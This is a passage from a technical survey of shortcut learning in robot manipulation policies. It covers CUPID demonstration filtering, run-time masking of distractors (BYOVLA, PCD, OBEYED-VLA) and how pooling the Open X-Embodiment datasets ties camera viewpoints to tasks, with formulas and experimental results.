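The book on top always predicts the correct pull, while a white background goes with the horizontal pull in only 60 of 80 cases. A diffusion policy trained on this data succeeded in 44% of 25 trials against a white background. It often pulled horizontally and made the top book fall. A policy can evidently rely on an imperfect cue even when a perfect one is visible, perhaps because a large change in background is easier to learn from than one extra book.

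CUPID looks for the demonstrations responsible for such failures. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Suppose the robot took action $a'$ in state $s'$ during a trial. The influence of a recorded pair $(s,a)$ on that choice is

$$\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a),$$

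where $\ell$ is the cloning loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the training set. The value is positive if extra weight on the recorded pair would have made the robot's action more likely. CUPID then scores a whole demonstration $\xi$ by averaging over trials $\tau$ of length $T$:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

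The return $R(\tau)$ is $+1$ for a success and $-1$ for a failure. When the robot wrongly pulls horizontally against a white background, the demonstrations that pushed it toward that motion lose points, and those that pushed against it gain points. (For diffusion policies, the exact probability of an action is hard to compute, so Agia and colleagues substitute a related quantity based on the network's noise predictions.)

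They used 25 trials to score the demonstrations, then discarded half of the demonstrations and retrained the policy. CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background, and successes rose from 11 to 21 in 25 trials (44% to 84%). Both samples are small, but the difference is large.

Demo-SCORE, an earlier method, uses the same kind of trials to train a classifier that distinguishes states in successful trials from states in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that look most like success. All the bookshelf trials had a white background, so the classifier couldn't use the background to separate successes from failures. It could use the book on top, because the robot tended to fail when it was there. The classifier therefore appears to have learned that a stacked book means failure. Filtering on that basis would discard demonstrations of the vertical pull, which the policy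 needed more of, and strengthen the false correlation. CUPID instead traced the wrong action back to the demonstrations the policy had learned it from.

Filtering demonstrations by apparent quality didn't help much either. DemInf, which scores predictable motions higher, gave higher scores to the more uniform horizontal pulls and brought negligible gains.

*ATHENA* (2026), a later method based on influence functions, used a similar box-handling task with three groups of demonstrations in a ratio of about 3:2:1. It increased the relative contribution of the group that separated appearance from action, and the robot then chose the right motion more often.

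Six years before CUPID, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) described a related problem with classifiers in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's images from the robot's, and the robot earns reward for images that the network classifies as the expert's. In a simulated lifting task, the researchers gave the expert's gripper a different color. A discriminator can then identify the expert by color alone, which makes its reward useless for learning to lift. Standard adversarial imitation performed worse, while plain behavioral cloning was unaffected because it uses no discriminator.

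TRAIL penalizes the discriminator if it can tell expert episodes from robot episodes by their first ten frames. Almost nothing has happened by then, so any difference must be irrelevant to the task. TRAIL solved the lifting task despite the color change. It also helped when two extra blocks lay on the table, where the ordinary discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

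### What each remedy needs

| Method | Needed besides the demonstrations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RECON, CIVIL | A person who marks or names the relevant objects | The person may mark the wrong thing, and a marked position may still be predictable from an irrelevant object |
| Causal-ACT | 50 scored robot episodes | The episodes must include scenes where the shortcut fails |
| CUPID | About 25 robot trials labeled as success or failure, then retraining | The demonstrations must already include enough counterexamples |
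| TRAIL | Many episodes of reinforcement learning | Early frames must show the irrelevant difference |

Marking suits cases where the teacher can point out what matters, and it requires no failed trials on the robot. Causal-ACT and CUPID don't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, but someone has to test the policy under conditions that expose it. If every bookshelf trial had shown a lone book against a white background, the horizontal pull would have succeeded, and CUPID would have had no basis in the results for removing the demonstrations of it.

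CUPID also can't repair the cup-and-bowl data, because every subset of those demonstrations still has the bowl beside the cup. One new demonstration with the bowl elsewhere would fix this in the noise-free linear case by forcing $w_b$ to zero. Neural networks need more than that. The bookshelf data contained 20 vertical pulls against a white background, but the policy trained on it failed in 14 of 25 trials.

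## Masking distractors and giving policies objects instead of whole images

A person can use markers or beacons to show a robot which objects matter, but a vision model can now do much of this work. A segmentation model, like the one CIVIL uses during training, can outline the objects named in an instruction. Software can then hide the other objects or pass only the named ones to the policy. Some of these methods work without retraining the policy, which saves a lot of computation for a VLA with billions of parameters.

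Current policies could benefit from help ignoring distractors. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation policies, success rates fell almost steadily as the number of distractors near the target increased. In the most cluttered scenes, approaching or grasping the wrong object accounted for nearly all of the drop.

### Painting over distractors at run time

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, developed BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), which edits the camera image before the policy receives it. It works in three steps:

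1. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the first image and the instruction, and lists the objects and backgrounds that have no bearing on the task. A segmentation model outlines them.
2. BYOVLA disturbs each of these regions in turn, by blurring objects and adding noise to backgrounds, and measures how far the policy's predicted motion shifts.
3. If the shift reaches a threshold, BYOVLA edits the region. It paints plausible background over an object (a technique called inpainting). For a background, it tries neutral colors until the shift falls below the threshold.

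The experiments counted only changes in position, so a policy's sensitivity to a region $r$ is

$$\Delta(r)=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|p_t^{k}-\tilde p_t^{\,k}\big\|_2 .$$

Here $p_t^k$ is the gripper movement that the policy predicts from the original image for step $t$, and $\tilde p_t^{\,k}$ is its prediction from the disturbed image. The sum runs over the $T$ steps of a chunk and over $K$ sampled chunks. The threshold was 2 mm for objects and 1 mm for backgrounds. For example, BYOVLA removes an orange if blurring it shifts the predicted movement by 3 mm on average, but keeps a knife if the shift is 1 mm. Hancock and colleagues first calculated an object threshold of 5 mm from a public dataset, then lowered it after a few trials in their toy kitchen, so the threshold would probably need adjusting for a new workplace.

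BYOVLA was tested on a real arm with two policies. Octo, an open policy with 93 million parameters, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials in a clean scene. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by about 40 points, and BYOVLA restored it to the clean level. OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot every time in a clean scene and 60% of the time in clutter. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of the lost 40 points. GPT-4o often failed to list the pot lids on the stove, which likely explains part of the remaining gap.

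Painting over every irrelevant object, without first measuring the policy's sensitivity to each, didn't restore Octo's performance. In one trial, the arm succeeded when BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a donut, but failed when the unselective version also removed a knife and a cup. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training scenes often contained such objects, so a cluttered kitchen was more familiar than an emptied one with inpainting artifacts. OpenVLA improved about as much with the unselective version as with BYOVLA.

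The distractors mostly interfered with how the policies handled the correct object, rather than drawing the arm to the wrong one. Octo's most common failures were closing the gripper too early and missing the target, even though the target's position varied by only 1 to 3 cm, less than the width of the open gripper. OpenVLA most often grasped the eggplant and then stopped without lifting it off the stove. These failures are shortcuts only in the broad sense that irrelevant objects affected the outcome.

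BYOVLA's call to GPT-4o takes up to three seconds, and its other steps take about two. It runs them all once, at the start. Repeating the measurement and editing at every step brought no benefit, but only the arm and the object it handled moved in these scenes. If people or other objects were moving, the edits would need regular updates, and a two-second pause is long for a policy that can otherwise make 13 predictions per second.

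*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, CGVD, that relies on the instruction instead of measuring sensitivity. CGVD protects the robot arm and whatever the instruction names, such as a spoon and a towel, then removes objects on a list of likely clutter, such as forks and spatulas. The segmentation model, SAM3, may mistake a spatula for a spoon, so CGVD scores each candidate under both names and subtracts the spatula score from the spoon score. A spatula that scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula gets $0.6-0.9=-0.3$, which is lower than the real spoon's result.

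In simulation, with 18 distractors that resembled the spoon, CGVD raised π0's success from 43.0% to 77.5% over 200 episodes. It needs 4.9 seconds of preparation and then adds about 0.1 seconds per step. On the other task, putting a carrot on a plate, CGVD consistently did worse than leaving the clutter in view. Moderate clutter slightly helped policies running without CGVD on this task, perhaps because their training scenes were full of objects.

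### Comparing predictions with and without the target

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, leave the distractors alone and hide the target instead. Their method, PCD, runs the policy on the full image $o$ and on a copy $\hat o$ with the target painted out. If an action is just as likely without the target, the target's appearance isn't the reason for it. PCD therefore favors actions that become more likely when the target is visible:

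$$\pi^*(a\mid \ell,o)=\frac{1}{C}\,\pi(a\mid \ell,o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid \ell,o)}{\pi(a\mid \ell,\hat o)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives back the original policy.

Suppose the instruction is to pick up a cup, which stands on the left. On the right stands a soda can that the arm often handled in training. With $\alpha=1$, PCD reverses the policy's preference:

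| Action | Probability, full image | Probability, cup painted out | Before normalizing | After normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Reach right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4 | 0.2 |

With $\alpha=0.2$, reaching left would get only 49%, and the policy would still slightly favor the can. The best $\alpha$ in the experiments was 1.0 for Octo, 0.8 for OpenVLA and 0.2 for π0.

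Wu and colleagues describe the corrected policy as insensitive to spurious features, but the formula has a weaker effect. Suppose the policy's probabilities are proportional to $f(a)\,g(a)$, where $f$ is the influence of the target and $g$ is the influence of everything else. Painting out the target leaves $g(a)$, so

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\; f(a)\,g(a)\cdot f(a)^{\alpha}=f(a)^{1+\alpha}\,g(a).$$

PCD amplifies the target's influence and leaves the influence of the shortcut where it was. A strong enough shortcut can still determine the action.

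OpenVLA outputs probabilities directly. Octo and π0 output only samples, so for them PCD draws 24 actions per image and fits a smooth curve to each action dimension, treating the dimensions as independent. Wu and colleagues tested all three policies on nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials per task and an automatic detector to find the target:

| Policy | Success alone | Success with PCD | Time per step alone | Time per step with PCD |
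|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.8% | 25.3% | 0.86 s | 1.77 s |
| Octo | 13.8% | 17.9% | 0.21 s | 0.39 s |
| π0 | 63.9% | 69.6% | 0.66 s | 1.09 s |

Some tasks got worse despite the average gains. Octo's success rate at closing a drawer, for example, fell from 31% to 21%. The team also fine-tuned π0 on six real-arm tasks, with ten demonstrations per task. PCD increased π0's average success rate by 108% in relative terms, and the time to complete a task grew by 24%. On the cube-stacking task, successes rose only from one in 20 trials to two.

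PCD helped in every altered scene the team tried, including scenes with new distractors, table textures and lighting. The way of combining the two predictions also matters. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that applies the contrast during each denoising step, gave π0 62.7% with the same kind of masked images, slightly less than π0 achieved alone. (Other researchers contrast runs with and without the instruction.)

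### Building the policy around objects

BYOVLA and PCD correct a policy that takes in whole images. Another option is to train the policy on objects from the start. An early example, *Pay attention!* (Abolghasemi, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2018), used the words of a command such as "push the red bowl to the left" to find the relevant part of the image, and trained the policy's vision network to reconstruct both the full image and a masked copy. When people waved their hands in front of the camera or put a paper gorilla in the scene during pushing tasks, the policy succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 7.5% for a similar policy without the attention component. The experimenters excluded trials that were already going badly before the disturbance, so these figures measure resistance to disturbance, not overall reliability.

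*VIOLA* (Zhu, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses a pretrained detector to propose boxes that are likely to contain an object, without identifying the object. In simulation, the policy takes the 20 most confident boxes. It receives each box's visual features and position, along with a summary of the whole image, the wrist camera's view and the proprioceptive state. A transformer learns from the demonstrations which boxes to use. *VIOLA* therefore never removes a distractor, and the policy can still learn to rely on one.

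| Simulated task | BC-RNN (no boxes): usual scene | BC-RNN: with distractors | VIOLA: usual scene | VIOLA: with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 62.8% | 46.7% | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| Stacking | 27.8% | 14.4% | 71.3% | 38.6% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 0% | 84.2% | 73.2% |

VIOLA was far better in every condition, but mainly because it was better at the tasks themselves. Distractors cost it 13 points in sorting and 33 in stacking, against 16 and 13 for BC-RNN, a policy with memory of past images. In stacking, both policies lost almost half of their successes. A version of VIOLA that used a regular grid of image patches did about as well as the original in stacking, and fell to 5.8% in the kitchen. (OREO, the object-hiding method, clearly beat plain cloning only in sorting.)

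Dividing an image into objects can help even when the task involves only one object. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, trained policies to pick up a cube in simulation and changed only the image encoder. Policies succeeded 55.0% of the time with an encoder that groups image features into a few object slots, and 32.6% with a single feature for the whole image. A dense grid with 16 times as many tokens did no better than the single feature. The slots reduced near misses, but not the failures in which the policy never grasped the cube. So part of the benefit of object-based inputs is better precision, as it was for the hand-marked objects in CIVIL.

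Newer systems use the instruction to choose which objects the policy sees. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called OBEYED-VLA. A segmentation model outlines every object on the table, and software numbers each one in the image. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, picks the numbers of the objects that match the instruction and finds the same objects in the wrist camera's image. The system blacks out everything else, then replaces the remaining pixels with estimated depth so that the policy gets each object's shape without its color or texture.

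The team fine-tuned the policies on 2,000 real-arm demonstrations. Each demonstration showed a single grocery item next to a bin, so a policy could learn to grab whatever was on the table and ignore the instruction. Four ordinary VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, succeeded at least 80% of the time with no distractors but fell below 10% as the number of distractors grew. The masked version of π0 still succeeded about 80% of the time with seven distractors.

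| Input to π0 | Four distractors, familiar objects | Four distractors, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 5% | 11% |
| Masked images, each camera handled separately | 71% | 57% |
| Masked images, objects matched across cameras | 83% | 70% |
| The same, with depth instead of color | 85% | 78% |

With full images, π0 succeeded less than 16% of the time. It would have done at least that well by picking one of the five objects at random and grasping it as reliably as it does on an empty table, so the clutter must have disrupted more than its choice of object.

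Masking turns a crowded table back into the one-item scene that π0 trained on. Qwen3-VL matches the instruction to an object, so π0 can keep grasping whatever it is shown. In another test that fits this reading, Vo and colleagues put one item on the table and asked for a different one. A correct mask then leaves the policy nothing to grasp. OBEYED-VLA correctly left the item alone in about 95% of trials, compared with at most 40% for π0.5 and 10 to 15% for the other VLAs.

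*Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (Meng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of telling similar objects apart, such as two red cans of different brands. The segmentation model SAM3 can find "a red can" but often confuses the brands. The team photographed each object up to 60 times and learned a short prompt for it, which takes about 15 minutes and leaves SAM3 unchanged. The policy receives only the relevant objects' bounding boxes, the image features inside their outlines, and the robot's state.

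They trained policies to store a can, push a box into a shelf and put a lid on a cup, with 120 demonstrations per task. A third of the 90 test trials had no extra objects, a third had two unrelated distractors, and a third had two lookalikes.

| Policy | Successes in 90 trials |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy with masks for the object's category, plus depth | 55 |
| Diffusion Policy with SAM3 guidance | 85 |
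| ACT | 42 |
| ACT with SAM3 guidance | 79 |

No method succeeded in more than 93% of trials when the target stood alone, so the SAM3-guided Diffusion Policy must have succeeded in at least 57 of the 60 trials with other objects present. Category masks protected the policy from unrelated distractors but not from lookalikes. With lookalikes present, the success rate of every method without the learned prompts fell to between 13% and 50%. Given the prompt for a new can, box or lid, the same Diffusion Policy handled the new object in 28 of 30 trials with the original training object beside it.

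### Where masking goes wrong

All of these systems depend on a detector. If it misses a distractor, the policy is no worse off than before, but if it mistakes the target for a distractor, the software erases the object the robot needs. When Song and colleagues turned off the checks that guard against this mistake, success fell from 77.5% to 65.0%. Vo and colleagues' segmentation model sometimes merged neighboring objects in dense clutter, so the policy received the target and its neighbor as one shape.

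Small errors at the edges may matter less. *Segment to Focus* (2026) tested this for models that learn from video by inferring the actions between frames. Its method still beat the alternatives when the masks were shrunk or enlarged until they overlapped the true outlines by only 40 to 60%. PCD is more sensitive to mask errors because it relies on removing the target from the image. On a can-picking task, PCD raised OpenVLA's success rate from 25% to 40%, but only to 27% when 60% of the masked pixels were left visible.

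Masking moves the problem of understanding the instruction from the policy to another model, which may also fail. If that model picks the wrong object, even a perfect outline doesn't help. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* includes TiPToP, a planner that uses a vision-language model and separate modules instead of one end-to-end policy. On a task with partly hidden objects, TiPToP succeeded almost twice as often as the best general-purpose policy, but its success also fell sharply with clutter. Some cues are also out of view, as Meng and colleagues point out with the example of a can whose brand nobody can read from above.

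An object that is irrelevant to the instruction can still block the robot's path. If the robot must put a spoon on a towel and a tall bottle stands between them, masking the bottle makes a collision more likely. Meng and colleagues and Vo and colleagues list obstacle avoidance as unfinished work. Hancock and colleagues chose distractors that didn't affect the required path, so their success rates don't measure this risk. CGVD also reuses a cleaned-up image from the start of the episode, so if the arm knocks a fork onto the towel, the policy's image may not show it.

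Masking can also hide a container the robot needs. "Put the ketchup in the bin" names the bin, so the software can keep it visible. "Put the ketchup away" doesn't, so a model has to infer where ketchup goes before the software can mask the scene safely. Some of Abolghasemi and colleagues' masks also hid the robot's arm, which is one reason they made their network reconstruct the full image too.

Edited images can impair a policy trained on ordinary ones. When Song and colleagues filled the removed regions with a flat average color instead of realistic background, success dropped from 77.5% to 56.5%. *ST-VLA* (2026) lists jittery motion as a common result of hard-edged masks. Training on masked images avoids the mismatch, but the policy may then depend on the masking software. In a mild example from *What Matters, When?*, π0.5 trained with a visual cue marking the target succeeded in all 25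 trials with the cue and in 20 of 25 without it.

Results in the same paper suggest that run-time masks may not be necessary. Under mixed distractors, ACT succeeded in 39.5% of trials on one task and 14.0% on another. Altering objects' appearance in the training images raised these rates to 100.0% and 64.0%, without marking the target at run time. For a team that can retrain its policy, this may be simpler than running a detector alongside it.

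Masking distractors does little to help a policy that has memorized the target's position. If the cup stood in the same spot in every demonstration, the policy can still reach for that spot from memory after the distractors are removed. Giving it the cup's bounding box doesn't force it to use the box either, because the coordinates never changed during training. VIOLA's ablations suggest that this happens in practice. Adding the boxes' visual features and positions raised sorting success with distractors from 48.3% to 62.0%, but lowered success with new object placements from 48.3% to 38.6%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the policy had overfitted to the box locations. Blanking out random patches of the training images raised success with new placements to 68.3%.

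PCD's formula has the same weakness. If the policy reaches for the old spot with probability 0.9 whether or not the cup is visible, the ratio is $0.9/0.9=1$, and the correction changes nothing. This could limit all three approaches considerably, since adding distractors to LIBERO scenes often lowers policies' performance less than moving the target does.

PCD's pair of images could at least help detect the problem. If painting out the cup barely changes where the arm goes, the policy probably isn't using the cup's image to find it. The test would need a clean edit in every camera view, because a leftover shadow or an unedited wrist-camera image could still reveal the cup's position.

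## Camera angle tied to the instruction

Masking can hide objects such as a soda can, but it can't hide the camera angle. Xing and colleagues studied how policies learn to infer the task from features like the camera angle. They tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of over one million robot episodes from many separate collections. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead.

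The test ran in SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates scenes from two OXE sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. The spoon task comes from Bridge, and the coke task occurs only in RT-1. The RT-1 surroundings probably triggered a scene shortcut. But the two sub-datasets differ in robot, background and camera, so this test can't show which cue mattered.

### Many narrow collections

To find out why OXE might encourage shortcuts, Xing and colleagues analyzed 27 of its sub-datasets, a selection that developers have used to train several policies. They ran the first image of each episode through two pretrained vision networks and scaled the resulting feature vectors to length 1. Their diversity score for a sub-dataset $D_i$ is

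$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\big]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of two randomly drawn images. The exponential is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. A larger $t$ means that images must be more alike to count as similar.

The score is roughly the number of distinguishable scenes in a sub-dataset. Suppose a sub-dataset has $N$ equally common scenes, and its images are nearly identical within a scene but very different across scenes. Two random images then match $1/N$ of the time, and the score is about $N$.

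The disparity score applies the same idea to images from different sub-datasets. With $m$ sub-datasets,

$$S_{\text{disparity}}=\frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\,y\sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\big]}.$$

Every OXE sub-dataset was much less diverse than the ordinary image datasets in the comparison, such as ImageNet and COCO. Even DROID, designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. Moving a robot to a new room for each episode is impractical, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks.

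The disparity results depend on $t$. OXE's sub-datasets look more alike than the ordinary image datasets do at low values, but less alike at high values, where only close matches count. The similarity at low values arises because nearly all of OXE's sub-datasets show indoor tabletops. OXE therefore consists of tight clusters that are fairly near each other but rarely overlap, a pattern Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

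The instructions rarely overlap either. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. But most sub-datasets involve picking, placing, opening and closing, so their instructions are worded similarly and have text features that lie close together.

Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In CMU Stretch, different scenes have different tasks. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people's activity changed the background over time, and these changes coincided with new tasks. Language Table also has clusters, caused by occasional lighting changes, but they're unrelated to the tasks and so create no shortcut.

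### Why pooling creates a correlation

Suppose two laboratories each collect demonstrations with their own cameras and tasks. Even if the instruction $u$ and the viewpoint $v$ are independent within each laboratory, pooling the data makes them correlated.

Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly. Let $s$ be the laboratory that an example came from, and measure entropy in bits:

1. Each laboratory supplies half the examples, so $s$ has an entropy of 1 bit.
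2. No instruction occurs in both laboratories, so the instruction reveals $s$. Its entropy is therefore the 1 bit in $s$ plus the average entropy within a laboratory: $H(u)=1+\tfrac12[H(u_1)+H(u_2)]$. The same reasoning gives $H(v)=1+\tfrac12[H(v_1)+H(v_2)]$.
3. Within a laboratory, the viewpoint carries no information about the instruction. All that the two factors share is $s$, so $I(u,v)=1$ bit.

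Normalized mutual information divides the shared information by the average entropy of the two factors. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Writing $C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$ gives

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

If each laboratory has one instruction and one viewpoint, then $C=0$ and the result is 1. If each has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the result is $4/12=1/3$.

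In the second case, the viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the instruction, which narrows eight possible instructions to four. To determine the task, the policy has to get the other two bits from somewhere else.

However, a lower value doesn't always mean a weaker shortcut. If each laboratory uses four viewpoints but only one instruction, $C=4$ and the result is $1/2$, yet every viewpoint still predicts the instruction perfectly. If varying the viewpoints helps in this case, the formula doesn't capture why. Sorting many viewpoints into two groups may, for example, be harder for a network to learn than telling two fixed views apart.

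The same derivation works for more than two laboratories. With $m$ equally large and completely separate sub-datasets, the instruction and the viewpoint share $\log_2 m$ bits. If each factor has four equally likely values in each sub-dataset, the shared information as a fraction of each factor's entropy rises from 0.33 for two sub-datasets to 0.70 for 27. This fits Xing and colleagues' warning that adding more data with the same fragmentation can make generalization worse.

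### When the datasets overlap

Laboratories can weaken the correlation by sharing some tasks or viewpoints. Xing and colleagues measure the overlap with $C_{\text{interleave}}$, which adds up how often each sub-dataset uses values that also occur in the other. It ranges from 0, when they share nothing, to 4, when they share every value of both factors. Their bound is

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+(4-C_{\text{interleave}})}.$$

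For example, suppose laboratory A has demonstrations of picking up a cup, laboratory B has demonstrations of picking up a sponge, and each has one camera. Both then add demonstrations of picking up a ball, which make up half of each laboratory's total. Each laboratory now has two equally likely instructions, so $C=2$. The ball has probability $1/2$ in both, so $C_{\text{interleave}}=1$. The bound is $1-2/5=0.6$. The exact value is 0.4, compared with 1 without the ball.

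The proof relies on an unstated assumption that shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, and the bound can fail without it. Suppose two laboratories use the same two cameras and the same two tasks. Laboratory A uses the first camera 90% of the time and does the first task 90% of the time, while laboratory B has the opposite proportions. Both laboratories use every camera and do every task, so the bound is 0, but the exact value is 0.32. Sharing tasks and cameras therefore doesn't remove the correlation between them if the laboratories use them in very different proportions.

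When several cues fit the data, Xing and colleagues suggest, networks favor whichever one differs more between sub-datasets. They support this with a linear model. Suppose the correct action is $+1$ or $-1$, the viewpoint is encoded as $\pm1$ and the instruction as $\pm0.1$. Both predict the action perfectly. But gradient descent from zero weights ends with the viewpoint supplying 99% of the prediction, because a small change in its weight reduces the error much faster. (In the earlier cup-and-bowl example, the two objects got equal weight because their positions varied equally.)

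OXE's images differ more between sub-datasets than its instructions do, so by this argument, policies should favor visual cues, which matches the coke can result. However, these differences were measured with separate image and text networks, and a VLA may represent the same inputs quite differently.

### Varying the cameras in LIBERO

Xing and colleagues then tested the theory in LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot moves a bowl to a plate. They removed the second bowl from the scene and built two sub-datasets, each pairing one range of camera angles with one set of starting positions for the bowl. The instruction changed with the bowl's position. They showed each of LIBERO's 50 demonstrations per task from four random viewpoints, giving 200 per task.

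The crossed tests combined positions from one sub-dataset with viewpoints from the other. Across experiments, the team varied four properties of the training data:

- **Viewpoint diversity:** how wide a range of camera angles each sub-dataset covered.
- **Viewpoint disparity:** how far apart the centers of the two ranges were.
- **Task diversity:** how many bowl positions, from one to five, each sub-dataset included.
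- **Task disparity:** whether the two sets of positions were intermixed on the table or in separate areas.

They measured the success rate on the crossed tests and a "degree of shortcut learning", which is the average score people gave the trials after watching a video of each one. A trial scored 1 if the arm clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. Unclear trials scored 0.5, including those where the arm aimed midway between the two places.

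This measure depends on human judgment, and Xing and colleagues don't describe any blinding or any check that evaluators agreed. An automatic rule, like Gerigk and colleagues' record of where the gripper first closed, would be easier to reproduce. The half points also lose detail, since a policy that always hesitates gets the same average as one that takes the shortcut in half its trials.

The experiments covered three models. Diffusion Policy receives no instruction. MiniVLA is a VLA with OpenVLA's general design but fewer than a billion parameters. The team trained these two models from scratch. They fine-tuned the third, π0, from its pretrained weights to test whether pretraining on large robot datasets would protect it.

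All three models could be made to rely completely on the viewpoint, with no successes on crossed tests. The shortcut weakened in all three when the sub-datasets were more diverse internally and differed less from one another. The shortcut degree fell first, and successes appeared only after further changes to the data.

Diffusion Policy was the only model that didn't benefit from more bowl positions. Xing and colleagues attribute this to its lack of language input. That's plausible, but Diffusion Policy also differs from the VLAs in its vision network, size and image resolution, and the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

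Because there is only one bowl on the table, a sound policy could find it by sight, without the instruction. A policy that fails by taking the shortcut reaches for an empty place while the bowl is in view elsewhere, so the camera angle is overriding visual information about the target as well as the instruction.

The team also chose camera angles that covered the range where each model's behavior switched. This is a sensible way to show that diversity and disparity matter, but the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary datasets produce the switch. The three models also can't be compared directly, because that would require a common setup.

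### Ten cameras for ten tasks

More variety can also strengthen the shortcut. In another LIBERO experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but assigned a different viewpoint to each task. MiniVLA's success on crossed tests dropped to zero, even though the researchers tested both versions on the same positions and viewpoints.

This follows from the formula. If two viewpoints cover five equally common tasks each, knowing the viewpoint narrows the ten possible tasks to five, and the normalized mutual information is 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, the viewpoint identifies the task, and the value is 1. The extra cameras have split two sub-datasets into ten, each with a single task.

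A laboratory could easily make this mistake by moving the camera whenever it starts collecting a new task. The recordings would look diverse because they contain many viewpoints, but moving the camera partway through collecting each task would be much more useful.

### A third object as a bridge

The crossed test of π0 described earlier used a physical AgileX PIPER arm with a camera on each side. All 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate came from the left camera, and all 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate came from the right. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration.

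Xing and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they added "bridge" data, which consisted of demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. In the other, they used only the existing demonstrations and converted every left-camera image into a right-camera image, and vice versa, with ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from a single image.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success on crossed tests |
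|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two tasks, plus synthetic views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The team ran only ten trials per condition. If each success rate combines the two crossed pairings, the rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes in 20 trials. The improvement from bridge data is large enough to be convincing, but the difference between the two remedies could easily be due to chance.

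The baseline shortcut degree of 0.6 is also weak evidence that the camera determined π0's choice, since picking between the two bags at random would give about 0.5. The score of 0 with bridge data is much clearer, because random choices would almost never produce it, even with only ten trials.

It's somewhat surprising that bridge data removed the shortcut completely, because a policy could still fit all the demonstrations with a partial shortcut. It could handle the third object when the instruction names it, and otherwise choose between the two bags based on the camera angle. The demonstrations don't rule this out because no one recorded the tissue bag task from the right or the snack bag task from the left.

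However, a policy that uses only the camera no longer fits the training data, because each camera now appears with two different instructions. Once the network has to use the instruction for one object, it may be simpler to use it for all three. Seeing the same task from both sides may also have taught it how the two views relate. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't rule out that any extra demonstrations would have helped somewhat, because no comparison policy received additional data without a bridge.

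In principle, the synthetic views should remove the correlation more thoroughly, since they supply both of the missing pairings. They didn't reduce the shortcut degree to zero, possibly because generated images contain artifacts. If a network can tell real images from generated ones, the camera still predicts the task perfectly among the real images, the kind it receives at test time. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that naively mixing real and synthetic images can corrupt the learning signal.

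### Swapping objects between scenes

Another way to repair existing recordings is to edit the objects and leave the camera view unchanged. To test this, Xing and colleagues made several cues vary together across two tasks. In one, the arm put a banana on a plate in front of the left camera, with a yellow tablecloth. In the other, it put a watermelon on a plate in front of the right camera, with no tablecloth. Each task had 20 demonstrations, with only the relevant fruit on the table.

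The editing works in three steps:

1. A segmentation system cuts the target objects out of the first image of every episode and stores them in a library.
2. In each training image, the software finds the object named in the instruction, erases it and fills in the background.
3. It pastes a different object from the library at the same location, then puts the original object back elsewhere as a distractor.

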